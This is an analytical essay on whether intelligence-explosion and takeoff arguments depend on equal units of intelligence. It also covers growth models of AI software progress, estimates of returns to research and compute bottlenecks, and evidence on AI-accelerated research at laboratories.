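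They then examined how a model's success rate changes as the level of a demand rises. A model might solve nearly all questions that need little specialist knowledge and few that need a lot. The level at which its success rate falls to 50% can serve as a measure of its ability, much as METR reads a time horizon off a curve. Adding a hundred easy questions to the test would raise a percentage score but leave this level roughly unchanged. Unlike an ECI score, this level also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

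Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings of each question's demands to train separate programs, called assessors, that predict whether a particular model will answer a question correctly, even if the model has never attempted it. A company could use such predictions to decide which tasks to give a model. An overall index score is less useful for this because it doesn't distinguish a question that needs obscure knowledge from one that needs careful attention.

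However, accurate predictions don't show that the levels are equal steps. If someone renumbered levels 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, a program that predicts by checking whether demands exceed certain thresholds would give the same answers, because a threshold between levels 3 and 4 would become one between 9 and 16. Zhou and colleagues also tested a program based on logistic regression, which is sensitive to the spacing. But if it predicted best with evenly spaced levels, that would show only that equal steps in demand go with equal steps in log-odds.

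A rubric orders the levels by describing increasingly hard requirements. Making the steps between them equal would require a common measure of difficulty, such as the share of adults who can meet each level. If 50% of adults could meet one level, 5% the next and 0.5% the one after that, each step would cut the share tenfold. The steps would be equal for that population, but one might be much easier than the other for a model. For now, the levels can show which tasks a model can handle and when models first reached a given level, without any assumption about the distance between levels.

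## Takeoff arguments that need equal units of intelligence

Philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about an intelligence explosion long before capability indices and time horizons existed. Their arguments concern takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In most of these arguments, they refer to amounts of intelligence without naming a scale. Hutter (2012) asked in *Can intelligence explode?* what it could mean for intelligence to explode. To find which arguments depend on equal units, we can check whether each premise about the size of a gain stays true when we renumber the levels of intelligence without changing their order.

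### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good published the original argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

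Chalmers (2010) fills in the steps in *The Singularity*. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a machine better than any that people could design, and therefore better than itself, since people designed it. If better machines are always better designers, its successor can do the same, and so on.

The argument that each machine can design a more capable one requires only that systems can be ranked by capability, not that intelligence has equal units. Let D(a) be the level of the most capable system that a system at level a can design. The argument assumes that D(a) rises whenever a rises, and that D(a) is higher than a for the first machine. Both assumptions stay true if the levels are renumbered in the same order.

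An endless series of better machines isn't necessarily an explosion, because each improvement could be smaller than the one before. Good's reasoning shows only that each machine would be more intelligent than the last. His claim that human intelligence would be left "far behind" also depends on how large the improvements are.

### One series of machines on three scales

In this example, each machine designs the next. On scale A, every gain is half as large as the previous one.

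| Machine | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 120 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 130 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 135 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 137.5 | 4 | 16 |
| Each gain, compared with the previous gain | Half | Equal | Double |
| In the long run | Approaches 140 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The scales are related by C = 40/(140 − A) and B = log₂ C. All three rank the machines in the same order and describe the same abilities, but self-improvement levels off on scale A, continues steadily on scale B and accelerates sharply on scale C.

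Changing the scale can turn bounded growth into unbounded growth, or the reverse, only because no machine in the example scores 140 or more on scale A. Suppose designing a certain drug requires a system that scores 145 on scale A. Scales B and C have no number for that system, because they assign every positive number to systems that score below 140 on A. Any scale that includes it must give it a finite number, and every machine in the series scores below that number. If the drug requires only 138, machine 6 can design it whichever scale we use.

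The order of the machines doesn't determine whether their intelligence is bounded. But if we define a level by what a system at that level can do, the choice of scale doesn't affect whether the series reaches it or in which generation.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers calls a system AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, if it is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. Ranking systems and humans by intelligence is enough to identify AI+, but identifying AI++ requires comparing the sizes of two gaps in intelligence.

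Chalmers lets δ be the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. He argues that each system will create a successor that is more intelligent by at least δ, and that enough of these steps add up to AI++. The argument relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system is always a better designer of intelligent systems, and better in proportion to its extra intelligence.

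The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series because every increase is at least δ. He added that a critic would have to deny the premise that each system will create a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself. For the machines in the table, McDermott would be right on scale A and Chalmers on scale B.

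Chalmers acknowledged the difficulty in 2010. He wrote that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. So he restricted the argument to measures that agree well enough with people's intuitive sense of intelligence. That restriction helps when comparing mice with humans, since almost everyone thinks the gap between them is wider than the gap between two people. It helps less with AI systems, where users' impressions differ from the ECI on whether GPT-3 to GPT-4 or GPT-4 to GPT-5 was the larger step.

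He also suggested defining δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, 49 generations are enough. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the series never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. This calculation requires a ratio scale, which needs a true zero, and nobody has said what zero intelligence is. Replacing the levels with their logarithms also turns constant 10% gains into shrinking ones. Levels of 100, 110 and 121 become 2, 2.041 and 2.083, so the gains are 2.07% and then 2.03%.

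As evidence for the thesis, Chalmers notes that a relatively small difference in design ability separated Turing, who could design a computer, from an average person, who could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small. This second doubt is central because the example compares a gap between people with a gap between machines, and there is no common unit for measuring both.

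Chalmers gives another version that replaces "intelligence" with two abilities: one that amplifies itself, such as programming, and one that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. He requires that better programmers can create proportionately better programmers. But under his formal definition, any positive numbers in the right order count as a measure of programming ability, although he mentions that one might require more of a measure. A supporter could therefore choose scale C, on which every machine is twice as capable as its creator. Any series of machines that keeps improving satisfies the requirement on some scale of this kind.

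The argument then depends on the other premise, which holds that for every level of scientific reasoning, some level of programming ability is high enough to guarantee it. If "every level" means every level that some possible system could have, this premise requires only that levels can be ranked. If the ability in question were designing the drug that requires a score of 145, the premise would be false for the machines in the table.

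Treating IQ points as equal units can also mislead beyond the range of existing tests. The economist Robin Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, partly because average IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this would add only 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ but not for AI++. Nobody knows what 90 points above the most intelligent human would mean, since no IQ test has been calibrated for that range.

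### Bostrom's equation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes growth in intelligence as a rate:

dI/dt = O / R.

I is the system's intelligence. O is optimization power, the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, the amount of effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If O grows in proportion to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R instead falls in proportion to 1/I, growth is hyperbolic and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite time. In Bostrom's example, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

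Recalcitrance depends on the unit of intelligence. If we renumber intelligence as J = f(I), the chain rule gives a new recalcitrance of R/f′(I). The same process then looks like this:

| Intelligence measured as | Recalcitrance | As the system improves |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1/I | Falls |
| ln I | 1 | Stays the same |
| −1/I | I | Rises |

Renumbering the levels doesn't change when the system reaches them. On all three scales, the system passes every level in the model before month 18, whereas exponential growth would never pass them all. But over any shorter period, renumbering can turn hyperbolic growth into exponential growth or a straight line. Bostrom writes that the system would run into the physical limits of information processing, so he doesn't expect the infinite growth to happen.

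Bostrom justifies falling recalcitrance by supposing that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with past improvements in hardware and software. Thorstad objects that past effort wasn't constant. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

Even for transistors, which can be counted, whether recalcitrance rose depends on the unit. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors grew about 3 million-fold over that period. The effort per doubling rose 18-fold, but the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance increased, which is true per doubling. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit, so by his definition it would have fallen steeply if intelligence were proportional to the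 number of transistors. Thorstad also rejects that proportionality, so the disagreement is again about which scale to use for intelligence.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) raises a broader objection. He argues that Bostrom's expectation of a fast takeoff depends heavily on treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit. He adds that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power, and that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse.

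MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom meant the equations "for illustration only" and that treating intelligence as a single dimension is inessential. It breaks the debate into several questions, including how long an AI would take to get from its first self-reinforcing improvements to superintelligence. The answer could be decades, months or hours, and measuring that time doesn't require a unit of intelligence if abilities define both the start and the end. Another question is whether improvements will accelerate, and answering it still requires equal units or a list of fixed levels with the time between them.

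### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much an AI's improvements help it improve itself further. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and introduces it by comparing it to a chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

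Yudkowsky describes three scenarios for AI: a "fizzle" with k below 1, a "combustion" with k slightly above 1, and an explosion with k much larger than 1. Neutrons can be counted, so whether k exceeds 1 is a fact about the reactor. If we replace neutrons with gains in intelligence, the machines in the earlier table have a k of 0.5 on scale A (a fizzle), 1 on scale B (the boundary), and 2 on scale C (an explosion).

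The argument that takeoff will fizzle starts from the observation that many tasks take exponentially more computing power for a linear gain in performance. An AI that does w units of work on itself therefore improves by log w. When it uses that improvement to work on itself again, it gets log(w + log w), and the series soon levels off. With 16 units of work and logarithms to base 2, its performance goes from 4 to 4.32 to 4.34 and never reaches 4.35.

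The expression w + log w adds performance to work, which assumes that each unit of performance supplies one extra unit of work. Suppose instead that each unit of performance doubles the work the AI can do with the same 16 units of hardware. Its performance then goes from 4 to 8 to 12 and keeps rising in equal steps. Both cases use the same logarithmic law, so to choose between them we would have to know how much more research a better system does. Performance would then be only an intermediate step in the calculation.

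Yudkowsky supports his case for an intelligence explosion by noting that getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he calls this an extreme oversimplification. The times can be measured in years, but he also has to assume that the later gain in ability wasn't much smaller than the earlier one. That requires ranking the two gains by size, which takes more than ranking the three species but less than a full interval scale.

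Yudkowsky also warns against drawing conclusions from a convenient definition. One proposal equates self-improvement with an increase in an isolated program's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the same result. This quantity provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. But the proof doesn't limit practical abilities, since an AI could invent powerful technologies without any such increase. Yudkowsky thinks a machine that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy, would matter whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

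### Sceptical arguments

Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion combines claims about amounts of intelligence with evidence measured in other units. He notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish get caught first. He also points to bottlenecks, the slow steps that limit how much a whole process can speed up. These claims are about drugs, dollars and time, so changing the scale used to measure intelligence doesn't affect them.

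Extending the fishing argument to AI requires equal units of intelligence, because Thorstad defines research productivity by the input needed for a fixed output. One approved drug is a fixed output, at least as a count, but it isn't clear which gains in intelligence at different levels would be equal. In the table of machines, productivity per generation falls on scale A and stays constant on scale B.

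World population is measured in a natural unit, unlike AI capability scores. A well-known model from 1960 implied that continued hyperbolic growth would make the population infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and because people can be counted, the slowdown can't be attributed to the choice of scale. Thorstad uses this case to warn against projecting rapid growth forward, and the warning is sound for anything with a natural unit. An AI score, however, could level off because AI has stopped improving or because of how the score's designers spaced the scale.

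Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites, among other evidence, the chess and Go ratings, where exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. This is a fair challenge to the claim that intelligence is proportional to hardware. But whether intelligence grows more slowly than hardware also depends on the units, and on scales that stretch the upper levels enough, it grows faster.

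He invited defenders of the singularity to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had done so. METR's time horizon, introduced a year later, has since grown by about 7 to 10 times a year. This shows that the pattern of linear gains depended on which measures he considered, though it doesn't prove that intelligence is growing exponentially.

Other sceptics say that problems get harder faster than minds get smarter. Suppose that ability and the difficulty of the next improvement are measured on the same scale, and that improvement stops once difficulty exceeds ability. In this example, the value on the second scale doubles with every 20-point increase on the first.

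| Generation | Ability | Difficulty | Lead on first scale | Lead on second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| 5 | 140 | 130 | 10 | 37 |
| 10 | 180 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty catches up in generation 10 on both scales, because catching up depends only on order. But someone looking at the second scale in generation 5 would see the lead growing and might predict that it would never disappear. We therefore need equal units to say that "problems are getting harder faster", but not to say that "the next improvement is now too hard".

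### Altman's observations about value

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On its own, this suggests steeply diminishing returns. But he also wrote that the economic and social value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", which on its own suggests steeply increasing returns. He concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

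If resources are r, intelligence is log r and value is g(intelligence), then value is g(log r), which depends only on resources. If the log is base 10, each tenfold increase in resources raises intelligence by one. In one example, value doubles with the first tenfold increase, then grows 8-fold, 32-fold and 128-fold with the next three.

| Resources | Intelligence | Value | Value per unit of resources |
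|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2 | 16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 512 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 65,536 | 6.6 |

If we renumber the intelligence column as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, intelligence becomes proportional to resources, and value no longer rises super-exponentially with intelligence. The other columns stay the same. Investors care about the last column, which here falls at first and passes its starting value only at the highest level of spending. Value that grows faster than every exponential of intelligence must eventually outpace resources, but Altman's two claims don't determine when. Evidence for his conclusion would have to compare money spent with value produced.

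His remaining observation, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, needs only order and dollars.

### Three ways to repair the arguments

One way to repair these arguments is to replace amounts of intelligence with thresholds. A follower of Good could say that machines will be able to run a pharmaceutical company without human help, rather than that they will leave people far behind. Chalmers's argument also works with thresholds in place of δ. Its defender would have to list a series of tasks ending with one that only a superintelligence could do, then show that a system able to do each task can build a system able to do the next. If there are 20 tasks, superintelligence arrives in at most 20 generations of systems, however uneven the steps between tasks are. Chalmers allows something similar when he says that the proportionality thesis need hold only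 for a limited number of steps. The same repair works for sceptical arguments that name something self-improving systems will never be able to do. It works for claims that growth is exponential or hyperbolic only if they are restated as claims about when systems will reach particular thresholds.

Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments need a measure of intelligence based on an output outside the tests, such as research. If I is the number of human researchers whose daily work a system can match in a day, recalcitrance becomes the effort needed to add one researcher's worth of work. Yudkowsky's k becomes the extra research capacity gained by reinvesting one extra unit of it. The choice of unit is no longer arbitrary, because the output of one round is the input to the next. Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find works in the same units, and Altman's works in money. Researchers would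 still have to decide how to compare routine work with rare insights, since a thousand average researchers may not be able to replace an exceptional one.

A scale on which a simple law holds would help with the claims that really are about amounts of intelligence, including Chalmers's original thesis and Thorstad's claim that intelligence lags behind hardware. The forum post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* treats any order-preserving scale as valid but proposes using the logarithm of effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. On that scale, success on most benchmarks follows a symmetrical logistic curve, and going from 10% to 90% usually takes an increase of 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude in effective compute.

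The post also estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 50 IQ points, with a range of 25 to 100. An IQ of 1,000 would then take about 10^18 times as much effective compute as an IQ of 100, which the post considers physically implausible. A commenter objects that the regular curves reflect how people design and release benchmarks, and the widths do vary fourfold. More importantly, some renumbering will straighten any steady relation, so straightening one relation is little reason to call a scale the natural one. The temperature scale has a stronger claim because it simplifies many separate laws at once.

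Even if the logarithmic scale had equal units, the estimate would limit only an AI's score. Bostrom imagined learning that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455 and asked, "then what?", since nobody could infer from the score what the AI could do. The same problem applies if physics limits an AI to an IQ of 500. Unless the score is linked to particular abilities, readers can't tell whether that AI would be a slightly better mathematician or could run the world's laboratories.

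## Takeoff arguments stated in compute, labour and time

Economists who study research count researchers and improvements, and ask how much extra research each further improvement takes. They rarely measure how clever the researchers are. Forecasters now apply the same method to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the algorithms, data and training methods behind AI while the stock of chips stays the same. Their arguments use compute, labour and time, which all have equal units and a true zero.

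### A growth model for AI software

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If a developer can reach a fixed level of performance with half as much compute as before, A has doubled. Let I be the research input, such as the number of researchers. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β).

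The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how the pace changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make A grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, A grows only 1.4 times as fast, for instance because the researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements get as A grows. If β is 1, a team of fixed size makes A grow half as fast each time A doubles.

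The ratio r = λ/β is known as the returns to research. With human researchers, r is the number of times A doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of the research input. With AI researchers, r also determines whether growth speeds up:

1. The hardware is fixed, and each AI researcher takes some compute to run. When efficiency doubles, the same hardware runs twice as many of them, so I is proportional to A.
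2. Putting A in place of I gives a growth rate proportional to A^λ × A^(−β), or A^(λ−β).
3. If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, growth slows down.

Eth and Davidson (2025) work through both cases in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They use a toy model in which progress consists of research papers and each AI system writes one paper a month.

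| Doubling of efficiency | AI systems at work | Papers needed, r = 0.63 | Months | Papers needed, r = 1.7 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Improvements get harder in both cases. With r = 0.63, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, but only twice as many AI systems are available to work on it. With r = 1.7, each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, and efficiency in the toy model becomes infinite after eight months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to push r below 1 long before then, though they don't know how much AI would improve first.

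Software progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson roughly compare this to the current yearly pace of AI progress, including gains from more and better chips.

### Why r needs no scale of intelligence

In the model, performance determines only whether two systems are equally good, so renumbering the performance levels makes no difference, as with other comparisons of inputs. The unit of compute doesn't matter either, because changing it multiplies A by a constant, which θ absorbs.

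But r needs more than the order of the A values. If an analyst used A² in place of A, every growth rate would double, and so would r. Erdil and colleagues note that for some measures of efficiency X, it isn't obvious whether A should be X, its logarithm or its exponential. When AI does the research, the feedback loop itself settles the question, because A has to be the quantity that the number of AI researchers is proportional to. (Most estimates measure the compute for training a system, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute for running one. In OpenAI's data on image recognition, the two kinds of efficiency doubled every 16 and 15 months.)

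A test score can still affect r through the way analysts calculate A. Developers of the chess engine Stockfish measure its progress in Elo points. Erdil and colleagues converted these rating gains into compute savings by assuming that doubling speed adds about 99 points, and estimated r at 0.83. The history of chess programs since 1957 gave a lower figure of 73 points per doubling. At that rate, the same gains would count as 36% more doublings of efficiency, and r would be 1.12. This change in the conversion rate alone would make the estimate imply acceleration instead of a slowdown. The 99-point figure is probably better because it comes from Stockfish itself, but draws can shrink the rating gain from extra speed as engines improve.

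### Better researchers counted as more researchers

In the arguments covered so far, AI systems that do research become cheaper to run but no better at research. In a forum comment, Whitfill writes research labour as a function of the number of human researchers, the compute for running AI systems and the compute for training them. Running compute determines how many AI systems there are, and training compute determines how good they are. His own analysis starts once an AI system can fully replace a human researcher, and from then on tracks only the number of copies.

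Eth and Davidson define "software" to include quality. In their model, an improvement in ability doubles software if it raises research output by as much as running twice as many copies would. The number of copies an improvement is worth depends on λ. If a better model doubles research output, it is worth twice as many copies of the old model when λ is 1, but four times as many when λ is 0.5, because extra copies get in each other's way. For some problems there may be no equivalent number of copies, if a thousand copies of a mediocre mathematician would never find a proof that one excellent mathematician finds in a week. Eth and Davidson admit that their unit is "murky" until AI can do all of the research.

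The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models research skill in standard deviations of human skill. Among people, this mainly indicates rank. On a bell curve, someone three standard deviations above average outranks all but about one person in 740. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation above average gets twice as much as an average researcher from the same experiments. If each further standard deviation doubles that again, an AI ten standard deviations above average gets 1,024 times as much as an average researcher. If each adds the same amount instead, the AI gets 11 times as much. Studies of human researchers could help to choose between these rules at three standard deviations, where they give 8 and 4 times as much, but no human researcher is ten standard deviations above average.

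Forecasters also translate efficiency gains into years of progress. A thousandfold gain equals 3.9 years of progress if efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, but 7 years if it grows 2.7-fold. Even if forecasters agree on the rate, "five years of progress in one year" means only that efficiency doubled as many times in one year as it used to in five. Readers who picture the change from GPT-3 to today's models assume that the next set of doublings will add as much ability as the last.

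Claims about how far AI will rise above human level need a further assumption. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out that explosive growth in A implies explosive growth in the number of AI systems, but implies explosive growth in their intelligence only if intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute grows. Whether it does can depend on the scale used for intelligence, as it did for the series of machines on three scales.

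### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues estimated r in several fields of software:

| Field | Period | Measure of research input | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | Tests of new versions per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
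| Logic solvers (SAT) | 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals, and three of the four include 1. The chess estimate isn't significantly below 1 either. Chess has the best data, with 255 measurements of efficiency. For each of the other fields, the researchers had only the average doubling time of efficiency. They combined it with broad prior assumptions about λ and β, and could not check whether the model fits. The reinforcement learning figure also measures how much data a system needs for training, not how much compute.

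The choice of research input can easily move r from above 1 to below 1. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and the number of researchers doubles every 13, dividing the growth rates gives an r of 1.4. If an analyst counts only a core group that doubles every 6 months, r is 0.67. The estimation method also affects r. In chess, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of testing gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. For the US economy, where A is output per unit of labour and capital, the fitted r was about 0.25, but Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that their measure of research had no effect on productivity.

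Later work mostly builds on these numbers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 as its default for software. Eth and Davidson start from the estimate for computer vision and raise it to a best guess of 1 to 4. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools around a model, might double r, and new capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. The allowance for new capabilities is less secure, because it treats an improvement in researchers' ability as an increase in their number. Eth and Davidson then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing amounts of compute, which AI researchers on fixed hardware would lack. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays constant once AI can do all of the research and that society doesn't intervene.

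*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive evidence that r is above 1, but it considers the data weak and the models misspecified, and it recommends targeted experiments. At present, r could plausibly be above or below 1. Forecasts that need more parameters are even harder to support. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that half of the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses from five laboratory employees.

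### Is compute for experiments a bottleneck?

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If millions of AI researchers had to share today's chips, most might spend their time waiting for results. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so more careful thought can make up for fewer experiments. When it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour soon achieves little without extra compute.

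The table shows research effort relative to today when compute stays fixed and labour grows, assuming both inputs have equal weight. The last row gives the condition Whitfill and Wu derive for an explosion.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times the labour | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited labour | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Condition for an explosion | β below 0 | r above 2 | r above 1 |

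If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers can only double the research effort. Growth in A then keeps speeding up only if β is negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible because progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. In a model where research needs compute of any kind, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute substitutes. In a second model, research needs experiments close to the size of the latest models, and these became more expensive relative to wages. The estimate then drops to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable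 from zero. This makes labour and experiments near-perfect complements.

Both results depend on rough data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially damaging to the second model because it holds the number of large experiments constant. Better records of how companies divide their compute would help, but they may not show how large an experiment has to be before its results are useful, which is what the two models differ on.

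Eth and Davidson offer several reasons why fixed hardware might not stop an explosion. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, end uninformative runs early, and focus on work that takes little compute, such as improving prompts. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, a one-off improvement in extrapolating from small experiments doesn't change the condition for an explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at it.

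Reducing the compute each experiment needs also helps less if the latest models keep growing. When better algorithms cut the compute needed for small and frontier runs by the same factor, and developers use the savings to train more capable models, a laboratory can still run only as many experiments at the frontier as before.

Training takes time as well. If every generation of AI took two months to train, progress could never become faster than one generation every two months. But developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, any number fits into 8 months. Gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models, so software would have to improve fast enough to do both.

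### More code and more research

AI already does some of the research, and companies have begun to publish figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic's staff went from copying snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 analysis listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa asks what this increase implies about research.

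Suppose researchers used to spend half of their time coding, and AI doesn't speed up the other half. In the simplest model, research output is the square root of code multiplied by other work. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive, because √8 is about 2.8. Kwa also varies how well coding can replace other work. These figures follow from his equations:

| Coding and other work | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
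|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| In between (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The gain hardly changes because researchers adjust how they spend their time. If code is useful only alongside other work, they spend less time coding as it gets faster, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for output to rise eightfold. If code can replace other work, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough.

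Equal numbers of lines of code don't necessarily represent equal amounts of useful work. In an early METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, and people also build tools of little value when writing code takes almost no effort. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and half of the new code is useless, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold, and the gain in research output falls to 1.6-fold. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

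Research also needs compute, so more productive researchers speed up the whole laboratory by a smaller factor than their own productivity gain. Kwa cites a formula in which overall progress rises with researcher productivity to the power 0.55. Under this formula, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and making them 1.6 times as productive makes it only 1.3 times as fast. An eightfold rise in the amount of code is therefore compatible with a modest effect on AI progress.

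Staff surveys could provide a more direct measure, but METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's survey was weak evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people judge their own speedup badly.

Some of the gain may also be temporary. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Suppose the robot can reach only the lowest 60 of a tree's 100 apples and picks them in an hour, after which people pick the other 40 at their usual pace. An analyst who measured software progress only during the equivalent fast period would overestimate how much AI had raised the long-run growth rate. A lasting increase would require agents that keep finding harder improvements.

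### Thresholds with a date

Other forecasts give a date for an ability instead of a growth rate. According to METR, a simple model that Kwa published in February predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. To check this, researchers would need a list of the tasks involved, a weight for each, and a test of whether AI can do it, but not a measure of how much more intelligent the successful system is than the one before.

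People doing the remaining 1% at their old pace would still limit research to 100 times its former speed.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI is enough to accelerate progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In the growth model, full automation can bring a large one-off increase in research labour, but progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1 and compute doesn't limit it. The paper notes that some authors have treated full automation as sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration.

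Suppose two laboratories fully automate their research on the same day, and each doubles its software efficiency in the first month. If r is 0.7 in the first laboratory and 3 in the second, five doublings take about 300 days in the first and 73 in the second. A forecast of the automation date would be equally accurate for both, but governments and the laboratory's own safety staff would have much less time to react in the second case.

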